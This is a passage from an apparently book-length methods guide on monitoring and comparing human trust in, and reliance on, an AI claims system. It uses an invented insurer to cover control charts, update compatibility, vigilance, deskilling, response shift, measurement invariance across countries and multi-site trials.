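A false alarm takes up a few days of an analyst's time. It can also lead a manager to retrain people who were doing nothing wrong, and after several false alarms, staff may ignore a real one. But mistakes accumulate when a real shift is detected late. If the team decides 4,000 claims a week and the shift in trust comes with the two-point fall in accuracy, each week of delay means 80 more wrong decisions. Reducing k from 3 to 2 would then prevent about 180 wrong decisions for each real shift, but there would be a false alarm every nine months instead of every ten years. For most insurers, preventing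 those wrong decisions would be worth the extra false alarms.

Adding charts makes false alarms more frequent. Six charts that vary independently, each with a k of 2.5, would together produce a false alarm about every 21 weeks.

These waiting times also assume that one week's average does not help predict the next week's. With trust scores it does, because people adjust their trust from its previous level. If successive weekly averages correlated at .5, z would vary about one and a half times as much as the formula assumes. The insurer's limits would then be only 1.8 standard errors from the baseline, and it would need limits of about 4.8 ± 0.28 to keep false alarms near the intended rate. It should check this correlation over several stable months before relying on the chart.

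### Separating four causes

An alarm shows that something has changed. The same rise in trust could come from a better system, careless handlers, easier claims or a change in how people understand the question. The way to separate these causes is to hold as much as possible fixed.

| What may have changed | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Run the current version on the stored test claims | Different recommendations |
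| The people | Give handlers stored claims with the old version's advice | Different RAIR, RSR or unaided accuracy |
| The cases | Compare results within each type of claim | Steady results within types, but a different mix |
| The meaning of the answers | Ask handlers to rate fixed descriptions of imaginary systems | Different ratings of the same description |

The analyst should run all four, because causes can overlap. A vendor might update the system in the same month that a storm brings in harder claims.

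### When the AI has changed

AI systems can change a great deal between two annual reviews. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR calculates the horizon from over a hundred software tasks, so a longer horizon does not mean that a claims system has improved as much. But a vendor who keeps up with the newest models may be supplying a very different product by the insurer's next trial.

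An update that makes a system more accurate can make the team using it less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that users learn where a system tends to err, and that an update can violate what they have learned. Suppose claims handlers accept every windscreen recommendation, on which the system is right 95% of the time. The system is right on only 75% of injury claims, but handlers check these so thoroughly that 90% of their decisions are right whatever it recommends. An update then brings the system to 90% on both types. With equal numbers of each type, the system's overall accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but the team's falls from 92.5% to 90% because handlers still accept every windscreen recommendation, and these are now wrong twice as often.

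Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for such updates, which *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes. The score approaches 1 as the new version makes fewer new mistakes, meaning errors on cases that the old version got right. In its simplest form:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version was right on 1,600 of the insurer's 2,000 stored claims and two candidate updates are each right on 1,700, so an accuracy report would show no difference between them. One update is still right on 1,590 of the 1,600 claims the old version got right, and scores .99. The other is still right on 1,500 and scores .94, because it gets 100 claims wrong where handlers may have learned to accept the old version's correct recommendations.

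Developers can also train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new mistakes only. A heavier penalty makes an update more compatible but may reduce its accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* tries to improve this trade-off by using each user's history of cases. An insurer that can't influence training can still calculate the score separately for windscreen and injury claims and warn the handlers whose work the new mistakes affect.

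The insurer can't count on handlers to notice when an update makes the model worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of how developers communicate updates, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust after an update reduced performance. It also cites evidence that simply telling users that a model has changed can help repair trust after failures. The insurer should therefore require notice of every update in its contract with the vendor, and run the stored claims each month in case the vendor fails to send one.

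### When the people have changed

If the system gives the same advice on the stored claims but handlers respond to it differently, the people have changed. The analyst should first compare only the handlers who took part on both dates, so that departures and new recruits aren't mistaken for changes in individuals.

Experience raises some people's trust and lowers others'. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who first used a coding assistant in a lecture and then on a longer project. Trust rose for 49.3% of them after the lecture and fell for 16.9%. Among those whose trust had risen, 48.6% reported a further rise after the project and 40.0% a fall.

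Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that people's reliance on language models grows from one trial to the next. Reliance was high from the start, at 83% in the first trial of one experiment. It fell to 21%, which was not clearly above chance, only among people who had been very confident in their own answer and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. Handlers who never learn how their claims turned out may therefore keep relying on a bad system, so seeded cases are useful for giving them feedback as well as for measurement.

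Some changes come from use alone. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over repeated sessions, several effects grew with the number of sessions, whichever version people had. People's sense of closeness to the model and their willingness to disclose information rose together, though the study can't show that one caused the other. If trust rises after an insurer redesigns its screen, the insurer should compare the rise with any change among handlers who still have the old screen.

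### Rare errors and falling vigilance

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A short trial with many AI errors could similarly overstate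 how well claims handlers catch errors in ordinary work.

Airport security screeners see seeded cases every day. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener responds, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. The insurer could give its handlers the same immediate feedback. But the inserted threats also make weapons seem more common, so they may increase the vigilance they are meant to measure. A handler who meets one planted error a week may likewise check more carefully than one who meets none, so the insurer should keep the planting rate constant to compare one quarter with the next.

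The catch rate can fall even as overall results improve. At baseline, the AI was wrong on 200 claims in every 1,000 and handlers corrected 45% of these errors, leaving 110. If a better system is wrong on 20 claims in every 1,000 and handlers correct only 20% of these errors, 16 remain. The insurer should report both the catch rate, which shows whether handlers still work as a safeguard, and the number of uncorrected errors per 1,000 claims, which shows how much harm gets past them.

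### Lost skill

Handlers who often accept advice may also become worse at judging claims themselves. The clearest warning comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

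The study did not assign patients at random. Once the AI was available, doctors may have examined different kinds of patient without it, or been busier. The drop is still large enough that an employer should check for a similar one, especially if it expects people to take over when the system fails.

A simple check is to hide the recommendation on a few ordinary claims and compare handlers' unaided accuracy with the baseline. Ten claims per handler each quarter give 400 judgements, with a margin of error of at least 4 percentage points if accuracy is around 75%. A fall of 6 points between two quarters would be barely distinguishable from chance, so the insurer should pool several quarters before drawing a conclusion. If skill is falling, regular work without the AI is an obvious remedy to try, and the insurer can use the same checks to see whether it helps.

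### When the cases have changed

A change in the mix of claims can look like a change in how people behave. Suppose handlers who are right at first keep their answer in .80 of cases when they get wrong advice on a windscreen claim, and in .40 when they get wrong advice on an injury claim. If each type makes up half of these cases, overall RSR is .60. After a winter of road accidents, injuries make up 80% of these cases, and overall RSR falls to .48 even though handlers behave the same way on each type of claim.

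To test for this, the analyst recalculates the later result using the baseline mix. Here that brings the figure back to .60, so the change in mix explains the whole fall. If the recalculated figure were .50, something else would explain most of the fall.

Claims can also become harder within a type, for instance when fraudsters start submitting convincing fake photographs. Recalculating by type would miss this. The analyst can run the current system on the stored claims and on a new random sample with carefully checked outcomes. If the system is still as accurate on the old claims but less accurate on the new ones, the claims have probably changed. The handlers' unaided accuracy on the new sample shows whether those claims are harder for them too.

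### When the answers have changed their meaning

A trust score can move although trust has not. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in answers to a questionnaire, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define as follows:

- Alpha change is a real change in the thing people are rating, with the scale and its meaning constant.
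- Beta change is a change in the standard people use, so that the same behaviour rated 2 on one date gets a 3 on another.
- Gamma change is a change in what people understand the concept to be.

In the claims team, alpha change occurs when handlers come to trust the system more. If they try a better assistant at home and begin to expect more of anything called "reliable", a lower score for the insurer's system may be beta change. If a data leak makes them start thinking of trust as a matter of protecting customers' records instead of accuracy, that is gamma change, and comparing scores from before and after the leak makes little sense.

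Beta change can reverse the apparent result of a programme. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although in interviews they described the course as beneficial. The researchers suspected that the course had changed people's idea of what counts as dogmatic, and proposed a "then-test", in which people re-rate their earlier state after the course, using their new standard.

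Suppose handlers' trust ratings averaged 4.8 at baseline and average 5.1 now, but handlers now rate their baseline trust at 4.5. By their current standard, trust has risen by 0.6, twice the 0.3 found by comparing the original ratings. But the retrospective rating relies on memory, and handlers who know that the system has improved may assume they used to trust it less.

Bedeian and colleagues avoid the need for memory by asking people on both dates how things are and how they would ideally be. For each person, the analyst fits a line to the ideal ratings of all the items:

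later ideal rating = a + b × earlier ideal rating

If a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, the person's standard has stayed the same. If a and b are both 1, every rating has moved up a point, so someone whose actual rating was 4 at baseline and is 5 today has not changed their view. If the two sets of ideal ratings hardly correlate, the person may be reading the items differently, and converting the scores won't help.

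This method works poorly for a trust scale. Most handlers would want a perfectly reliable system, so nearly all their ideal ratings would be 7 on both dates, and the analyst could not fit a useful line. Bedeian and colleagues also assume that an ideal can't change unless the concept does, but a handler might sensibly decide after a year that it would be better to trust the system less.

Fixed descriptions avoid both problems. Each quarter, the insurer could ask handlers to rate the same three imaginary systems, such as ones that are right on 70, 80 and 95 claims in 100. If all three ratings fall by half a point, handlers have probably become stricter. If those ratings hold steady while the score for the real system falls, a genuine drop in trust is more likely. A short interview is still the best way to find gamma change, because handlers can explain what they had in mind when they answered.

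Large organisations can test for all this statistically. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) sets out a four-step procedure. The analyst first fits a model of how the items relate to the underlying attitude on both dates, then tests whether those relations have stayed the same. If they have not, the third step locates the items responsible. An item that starts or stops reflecting the attitude suggests that people have redefined the attitude (gamma change). If people at the same underlying level now give an item a higher or lower answer, they have recalibrated that item (beta change). The last step estimates the real change after allowing for these shifts.

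*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* applies a similar sequence of tests to a patient questionnaire. The first test checks whether the items still belong to the same factors. Forty handlers are too few to fit a factor model, so the insurer would have to rely on the fixed descriptions and interviews. The same tests of measurement invariance also apply to comparisons between organisations.

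### Problems that monitoring creates

When people stop answering the survey, the average trust score can change even if nobody's trust has. If the ten handlers with the lowest scores, averaging 3.6, stop answering, the team's average rises from 4.8 to 5.2 and the EWMA chart raises an alarm in the third week. The insurer should chart the response rate beside the trust score and compare scores only for people who answered on both dates. Someone the dropouts don't report to should also ask them one question in person.

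People who answer the same items every week may stop reading them. If a random quarter of the team were surveyed each Friday, each person would answer about once a month, but the weekly average would vary more. If its standard deviation rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the chart would take roughly 8 to 11 weeks to detect a shift of 0.3, instead of about five. That delay is acceptable for a team that also has seeded cases, which are more likely to reveal a dangerous change. Staff are also more willing to keep answering if managers tell them what the last results led to.

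Asking people about their trust in an AI can change that trust. McGrath and colleagues warn that answering the 12-item scale may influence how people work with an AI. A handler asked every Friday whether the system is reliable may start looking for errors. The insurer can test this by randomly assigning half the team to answer weekly and half quarterly. If the weekly group catches more seeded errors over the year, the questions are probably prompting people to check, and the quarterly group's catch rate is the better guide to ordinary work.

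Trust scores stop being useful once someone's pay depends on them. A supervisor who earns a bonus for a team average of 5.5 has a reason to discourage complaints about the system, and handlers who like the supervisor have a reason to tick 6. The insurer should not set a target for trust. If it wants a target, the rate of wrong decisions in a random audit is closer to what it cares about.

Handlers can warn each other about seeded cases, so the insurer should retire each case after a few uses and check whether the last handlers to see it do better than the first.

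Monitoring also gives an employer a record of who doubts its system. Handlers who expect a manager to read their answers will give safe ones, so privacy affects data quality as well as staff. Someone outside the management line should hold the codes that link answers over time, and managers should see results only for groups of at least ten. This rule can still reveal one person's answer. If eleven handlers average 4.82 and the remaining ten average 5.00 after a colleague leaves, anyone can work out that the colleague answered 3, provided the others' answers stayed the same. The insurer should hold back a group's figure when only one or two people have joined or left.

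Before launch, the insurer should agree in writing with staff which records it will keep and for how long, and that it won't use survey answers or seeded cases to discipline anyone. It should tell them that seeded cases exist, but not which files they are. A handler who repeatedly misses planted errors may need training, which a trainer can arrange privately without giving a manager the score.

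## Checking that scores mean the same in different organisations

Suppose the insurer in the invented example has a sister company abroad, where another 40 claims handlers use the same AI system. Their trust averages 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.8 at home. This gap is not enough for a manager to conclude that the foreign team trusts the system more and set out to copy its methods. With 40 people in each team and answers that typically vary by about a point, a gap of 0.4 could be due to chance. Even with thousands of handlers, the same gap would not prove that trust was higher abroad.

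The translation may have made an item easier to agree with, for instance by changing "reliable" to a phrase closer to "usually works". When answering questionnaires, some people avoid the ends of a scale, and others tend to agree with any statement. The teams may also have different systems in mind, if handlers abroad mostly see windscreen recommendations and those at home mostly see injury claims.

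Software defaults can also differ. If the foreign version fills in the AI's recommendation and asks the handler only to confirm it, handlers may notice fewer errors. Their higher score would then reflect real trust, but copying their methods would be a mistake. Two organisations that share a language avoid the translation problem but not the others.

### Three levels of comparability

Factor analysis treats each answer as the product of an underlying attitude:

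answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. The intercept shows how easy the item is to agree with at any given level of trust. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the item.

Measurement invariance requires parts of this model to be the same in every group. Researchers distinguish three main levels, and each also requires the levels above it in the table.

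| Level | What is the same in both teams | What the insurer may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure: the same items belong to the same factors | Which attitudes the questionnaire measures, but no scores |
| Metric | Loadings: a rise in trust moves each answer equally far | Links, such as whether trust predicts reliance, and changes over time if the intercepts stay constant |
| Scalar | Intercepts: people with equal trust give equal expected answers | Average scores |

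To test a level, an analyst forces the loadings or intercepts to be equal in all groups and checks how much worse the model fits. A common limit is a fall of .010 in CFI, one of the fit indices described earlier.

Suppose both claims teams answer the three-item S-TIAS and trust the system equally, at 4.0. Every loading is 1, and every intercept is 0 except that of the translated reliability item, which is 0.6.

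| Item | Home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the system | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Finds it reliable | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Can trust it | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.2 |

If a bad translation shifts scores on one item by 0.6 points in one organisation, it creates a false gap of 0.2 points in the average score on a three-item scale. On a 12-item scale, the gap would be only 0.05 points, so a single bad translation distorts short scales more.

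Tests of invariance cannot detect a bias that raises every answer by the same amount. If every answer abroad were 0.4 too high, the intercepts would still look equal, because the shift would look exactly like more trust. Items about distrust help because a habit of agreeing raises both trust and distrust scores, whereas real trust usually raises the first and lowers the second. This is another reason to keep the two scores of the Jian scale separate.

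### Where equal intercepts failed, and where they held

*Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (Talik, Talik and Grassini, 2025) compared 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the US. The scale's four items, rated from 1 to 10, cover whether AI will improve the respondent's life, whether it will improve their work, whether they will use it in future, and whether it is positive for humanity.

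The same one-factor structure fitted all three countries. The loadings could be treated as equal only after the researchers let the humanity item's loading differ between countries. Forcing the intercepts to be equal clearly worsened the fit, lowering CFI by .025, so Talik and colleagues advise against comparing the three countries' average attitudes.

They attribute the trouble with the humanity item to culture, but the translation may also have caused it. The English item describes AI as positive for humanity, while the Polish version adds that AI brings humanity benefits. A person could accept that AI brings benefits and still doubt that it is positive overall.

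The published averages show how much one item can matter:

| Item | Poland | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| Will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use it in future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| Positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |
| Average of all four | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Average without future use | 5.33 | 5.24 | 5.83 |

The US leads Poland by about half a point on three items but by 1.31 points on future use. People may expect to use AI because their employer requires it, whatever they think of it, so this item may have a higher intercept in the US. Leaving this item out reduces the US lead over Poland from 0.7 to 0.5 points. It also reverses the order of Poland and the UK, although they are very close either way.

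Equal intercepts did hold for the five-item scale in Oksanen, Osma and colleagues' (2026) *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*. They collected 20,173 responses in 12 countries on six continents. The scale measures people's confidence that they can learn to use AI, not their trust in it. Its items are about the respondent's own abilities, which may make them easier to compare than items about "AI", which can mean different products to different people.

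Even this result does not make the national averages fully comparable. The Brazilian and South African samples leaned towards people with more education and better access to technology. Invariance means the questionnaire works the same way for the people who answered, but those people may not represent their country.

### The Human-Computer Trust Scale in five countries

The closest test to the insurer's problem is about trust itself. In *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025) surveyed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia. Participants watched a two-minute video about police facial recognition in China and London and imagined such a system in their own country, so they had roughly the same technology in mind.

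Before the main test, the researchers removed two items that had performed poorly, one about functionality and one about caution, which left nine. The caution item, "I must be cautious when using facial recognition systems", was meant to reflect perceived risk. Perceived risk accounted for 84% of the variation in answers to this item in Estonia but none in Mongolia. Perhaps Mongolian respondents saw caution as ordinary good sense and not as a sign of danger.

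They then used MICOM (measurement invariance of composite models), which tests whether the items combine into a score in the same way in two groups, rather than testing loadings and intercepts. They applied it to four parts of the scale and to three extra items on trust. In the results, "structural assurance" means the belief that laws and technical safeguards protect users.

| Pair of countries | Scores that failed the test |
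|---|---|
| Brazil and Singapore | None |
| Singapore and Estonia | None |
| Malaysia and Mongolia | None |
| Brazil and Estonia | Benevolence |
| Brazil and Mongolia | Trust |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Trust |
| Singapore and Mongolia | Trust |
| Estonia and Mongolia | Structural assurance |
| Malaysia and Estonia | Perceived risk, trust |
| Brazil and Malaysia | Benevolence, perceived risk, trust |

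Three of the ten pairs passed on every score. One passage in the paper gives the number of failed pairs as three, but the detailed results show seven. Ten of the 50 tests failed, whereas two or three would be expected to fail by chance alone.

A pass means only that the test found no clear difference between two countries, and with 107 to 133 people per country it could easily miss one. Brazil matched Singapore and Singapore matched Estonia, but Brazil did not match Estonia, which would be impossible if a pass proved equality.

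Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas regard scores as comparable within the three pairs that passed. But MICOM has no separate test for intercepts. If translation raised the answers to one item by 0.6 points, that item would still combine with the others in the same way, so the pair would pass and the false gap would look like a real difference in averages. The samples also differed in gender, since about two-thirds of the Brazilians were men and two-thirds of the Singaporeans were women.

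The structure of trust can change with experience of a system as well as with country. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found two dimensions of trust before people had used a system and three afterwards. They asked about different products at the two stages, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an insurer should be wary of comparing trust scores from a team that has used its system for a year with scores from one that is about to start.

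### How far a correction can change a ranking

Comparing trust in scientists across countries raises the same measurement problem as comparing trust in human-AI teams across organisations. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, using 12 items about scientists' competence, benevolence, integrity and openness, and ranked the countries and regions by their average answers. Yang and Ma (2026) re-analysed these data in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness* and found that equal intercepts did not hold.

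They recalculated the scores with a method called alignment, which allows for differences in how items work. This changed the ranks of 62 of the 68 countries and regions. Most moved only a little, but Uruguay fell 15 places and South Korea 11, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose 12.

The figure of 62 is less striking than it sounds, because many countries had almost the same score, and almost any recalculation would change their order. In the corrected ranking, for example, seven consecutive countries lie within 0.07 points of each other, while the standard errors of the country averages range from 0.027 to 0.169.

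The correction also changed what the score covered, because alignment produced usable results for only two of the four dimensions (competence and openness, according to the paper's text). Countries' positions may therefore have changed partly because the score no longer included benevolence and integrity. A fairer test of alignment would compare corrected and uncorrected scores for the same two dimensions.

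### What a 47-country survey of trust in AI can support

The best-known ranking of countries by trust in AI comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The share ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

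Their methods appendix describes several steps towards comparability. Professional translators translated each questionnaire, and separate professional translators translated it back into English. Respondents read the same definition of AI and a description of one randomly assigned application: generative AI, healthcare, human resources or AI in general. Each multi-item measure was internally consistent, with alphas from .81 to .96.

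The appendix reports no test of equal loadings or intercepts across countries, and back-translation, alpha and pilot studies cannot replace one. Translating an item back into English can confirm its literal meaning but miss how strong it sounds, which is partly why Talik and colleagues chose another method of translation. Adding 0.6 to everyone's answer to an item within a country leaves alpha unchanged, so alpha cannot detect such a shift. The two large pilot studies were run only in the US, the UK and Australia, so they could not show how the items would come across in Japanese or Arabic.

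Gillespie and colleagues also examined the makeup of their samples. People over 65 were underrepresented in eight countries, and samples in emerging economies tended to include too many graduates. The country differences remained after they controlled for age and education, so sampling is a less likely explanation. However, these controls do not test whether people in different countries with the same level of trust would give the same answers.

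The survey's other questions help show which differences are safe to interpret. In this table, trust is scored from 1 to 7 and the other two measures from 1 to 5.

| Country | Trust | Expected benefits | Perceived risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Finland | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Colombia | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Japan | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Nigerians reported 2.1 points more trust than Finns but slightly smaller risks, so a general habit of giving higher answers is unlikely to explain the gap in trust. Colombians gave higher answers than the Japanese on all three measures. They may expect both more good and more harm from AI, or they may just use the upper part of the scale more, so their half-point lead in trust is much less certain.

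The order of countries in the middle of the ranking supports few conclusions. Eighteen countries, including Australia, Sweden, Poland and the US, have average trust between 3.6 and 3.9. If a habit in how people answer surveys shifted every score in one country by 0.2 points, that country could move past many of the others. For a company with offices in these countries, their places in this ranking are not a good reason to plan different training for each.

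Comparisons within a country are safer, because a translation or answering habit that affects both scores equally does not change the difference between them. Healthcare was the most trusted of the four applications in 42 of the 47 countries. An insurer could likewise compare trust in recommendations on windscreen and injury claims within each team, then check whether both teams show the same pattern.

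### The 17-country trend

Gillespie and colleagues also compared results from 17 countries with those from their late 2022 survey. Willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% overall and declined in 12 of the countries. On the seven-point scale, it fell from 5.0 to 4.4 in Brazil and from 4.2 to 3.6 in Germany. Even if response habits explained the whole 0.8 gap between these two countries, willingness would still have fallen by 0.6 in each, provided each country's habits stayed the same.

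The trend is therefore stronger evidence than the ranking, but it also has weaknesses. Different people answered on the two dates. Some measures gained or lost items, and the researchers recalculated the averages from items that were the same or substantively similar. The first survey also took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so respondents may have had different products in mind when asked about "AI systems" two years later. The data support a fall in stated willingness to rely on AI in most of these countries. They do not show which country's trust fell furthest, because comparing the size of the falls would also require equal loadings.

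### Remedies and their limits

**Partial invariance** keeps most items equal across groups and lets the faulty ones differ. In the earlier example, an analyst who freed the intercept of the reliability item would find equal trust in the two teams. But the answers would be the same if trust abroad were 4.6 and the other two items scored 0.6 points too low. Statistical analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. Analysts usually prefer the one with fewer faulty items, which is sensible but still an assumption. Asking a few handlers how they read the items is a better guide.

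Removing an item can also change what a scale measures. Without its item on humanity, the AI attitude scale covers only what people expect AI to do for them personally.

**Alignment** suits surveys of many countries, where freeing items one by one would be impractical. It starts from a model in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts, then finds the group averages that leave most items nearly equal across groups and only a few clearly different. If most items differ substantially, the method can't align the groups reliably. It also needs far more people than two claims teams can provide.

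**Anchoring vignettes** are fixed descriptions that everyone rates, like the imaginary systems suggested earlier for monitoring. Suppose both teams read about an imaginary system that is right on 80 claims in 100. Handlers at home rate it 4.0 and handlers abroad rate it 4.4. They rate their own system 4.8 at home and 5.2 abroad. Both teams therefore rate their own system 0.8 points above the imaginary one, and the apparent difference in trust disappears.

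This works only if both teams understand the description the same way and apply the same standard to it as to their own system. If customers abroad can easily appeal against a refusal, handlers there may see 20 errors in 100 as less serious. Their higher rating would then reflect a real difference in circumstances, so subtracting it would be wrong.

**Comparing changes** in scores removes any difference between organisations that stays constant. Suppose the average trust score rises from 4.2 to 4.8 at home and from 4.9 to 5.2 abroad after both teams receive the same training. The home team's score rose twice as much, despite being lower. The comparison still requires equal loadings, meaning that the same change in trust moves answers equally far in both places. If answers abroad move only half as far, trust rose equally in both teams. A team that starts near the top of the scale also has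 less room for its score to rise.

With only 40 people in each team, the insurer can't test invariance properly. It can instead compare the gap item by item, add two or three vignettes, and interview a few handlers in each country. If one item produces most of the gap, the insurer should check the translation before looking for a cause in management or culture.

### Is the requirement too strict?

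Critics of invariance testing object that no two countries will ever have exactly equal intercepts. With tens of thousands of respondents, a test can detect differences too small to matter, and researchers who always followed its result might never compare countries at all. An unequal intercept can also reflect a real difference between the countries, such as employers in one requiring staff to use AI.

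The cutoffs for passing are partly arbitrary too. In the data on trust in scientists, Yang and Ma found that the four-factor model fitted acceptably in 24 to 56 of the 68 countries and regions, depending on the criteria and on whether they weighted the answers to match the population. They also concluded that equal loadings held, although Cologna and colleagues had concluded from the same dataset that they did not.

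The objection is a good reason not to treat a cutoff as decisive, but it doesn't make it safe to compare averages without testing. Differences in how items work matter when they are large enough to change the conclusion. In the AI attitude data, the US stays 0.5 to 0.8 points ahead of Poland whichever single item the analyst leaves out, but the order of Poland and the UK depends on which item that is. A careful report could describe the US lead as probable and treat the other two countries as level. The 12-country result shows that equal intercepts are sometimes achievable, at least for a short scale about a narrow subject.

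### Behaviour needs matched cases and defaults

Records of what people do avoid the problems of translation and rating habits, but software can create false differences in behaviour between organisations, just as a faulty questionnaire item can create false differences in scores.

Suppose handlers in both teams are too rushed to consider 20% of their claims and accept whatever option the software has preselected. On the remaining 80%, they agree with the AI 85% of the time. At home, the software preselects the AI's recommendation, so the agreement rate is 20% + (80% × 85%), or 88%. Abroad, it preselects referral to a senior colleague, so the rate is 68%. The gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from the default. A rule that handlers must write a justification whenever they overrule the AI could have a similar effect.

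The mix of cases also affects RSR. An office that handles more injury claims can have a lower RSR than another office even when skill and trust are the same, just as a winter of road accidents lowered the team's RSR in the earlier example.

The insurer should therefore give both teams the same stored claims and advice, on a screen with the same defaults and the same steps for accepting or overruling the advice. If the law differs between the countries, the insurer should use only claims that have the same correct outcome in both. This trial shows how the teams respond under equal conditions. The insurer still needs each office's ordinary records, because a bad default on an office's usual screen affects real customers even if that office's handlers do well in the trial.

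Not every rate is comparable even when the claims are matched, because RSR counts only cases that a handler first judged correctly. If the home team is right on 75% of claims before seeing the advice and the foreign team on 60%, the foreign team's RSR probably covers easier claims. The insurer can reduce this problem by comparing RSR only on claims that nearly everyone in both teams gets right unaided, but the result will show little about the hardest decisions.

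## Testing which ways of building trust work across organisations

Suppose the invented insurer adds a display of the AI system's confidence in each recommendation, and RSR in its claims team rises from .60 to .75. The sister company abroad asks whether it should buy the display too. Even a perfect trial at home wouldn't settle this, because the effect may depend on conditions in the home office. Handlers there might have more time to read the display, or the confidence figures might be accurate only for domestic claims. To learn whether a trust mechanism works elsewhere, several organisations have to introduce the same mechanism, measure the same outcome and compare the effects.

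### Making the sites comparable

Two organisations may both report using second checks, even though in one a colleague decides each claim afresh and in the other a supervisor skims the file and signs it. If their results differ, nobody can tell whether the organisations or the checks caused the difference. A written protocol should therefore separate what every site must do from what each may adapt. For the confidence display, every site might show a percentage beside the recommendation and give handlers the same 20-minute introduction, but choose its own language and layout. The percentage must also match the system's accuracy on each site's own claims. If recommendations marked 90% are right only 70% of the time abroad, the display gives handlers there false information, so the study is testing a different mechanism at that site.

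Each site should also record who used the mechanism. Suppose the display raises RSR by .20 among handlers who read it and has no effect on the rest. If 80% read it in one office and 20% in another, average RSR will rise by .16 in the first and .04 in the second, even though the display has the same effect on its readers in both.

Every site should measure appropriate reliance as the shared outcome, rather than increased trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a 2026 experiment, found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their trust in an AI. Nearly all of the increase (0.239 of 0.255 points) was associated with an increase in how well people felt they understood the AI. Neither rating shows whether people could tell right advice from wrong. Sites should report both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), because one can rise while the other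 falls.

Within each site, the organisation should randomly choose who gets the mechanism, or who gets it first, as in the staggered launch described earlier.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows that this design is feasible on a large scale. About half of the 7,137 employees in the study, drawn from 66 large firms, were randomly assigned to receive Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The researchers compared each person's change in work habits with that of colleagues at the same firm. Access reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access, the reduction was 3.6 hours. A trial of a trust mechanism could likewise report both the effect of offering it and the effect of using it regularly.

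Use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the lowest firm to 75% at the highest. The firm a person worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while industry explained less than a fifth as much. Some of that gap arises because there are more firms than industries, but with roughly 3,500 people in the analysis, 66 firms would explain only about 2% of the variation by chance. An insurer therefore can't assume that a practice that worked for other insurers will work for it too. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management practices matter but had no measure of them.

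The experiment measured use and working time, not whether people followed good advice. Random assignment makes the comparison within each firm fair, but the firms weren't typical. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, explains that Microsoft invited only very large firms, and that most of them left their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because half the participants would get no licence.

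### A model of effects that differ between sites

A simple model treats each site's result as the sum of three parts:

observed effect = μ + site deviation + sampling error

Here μ is the mean effect across all organisations of the kind studied. The site deviation is one organisation's true effect minus that mean, and its variance is τ² (tau squared). The sampling error arises because each site tests a limited number of people and cases.

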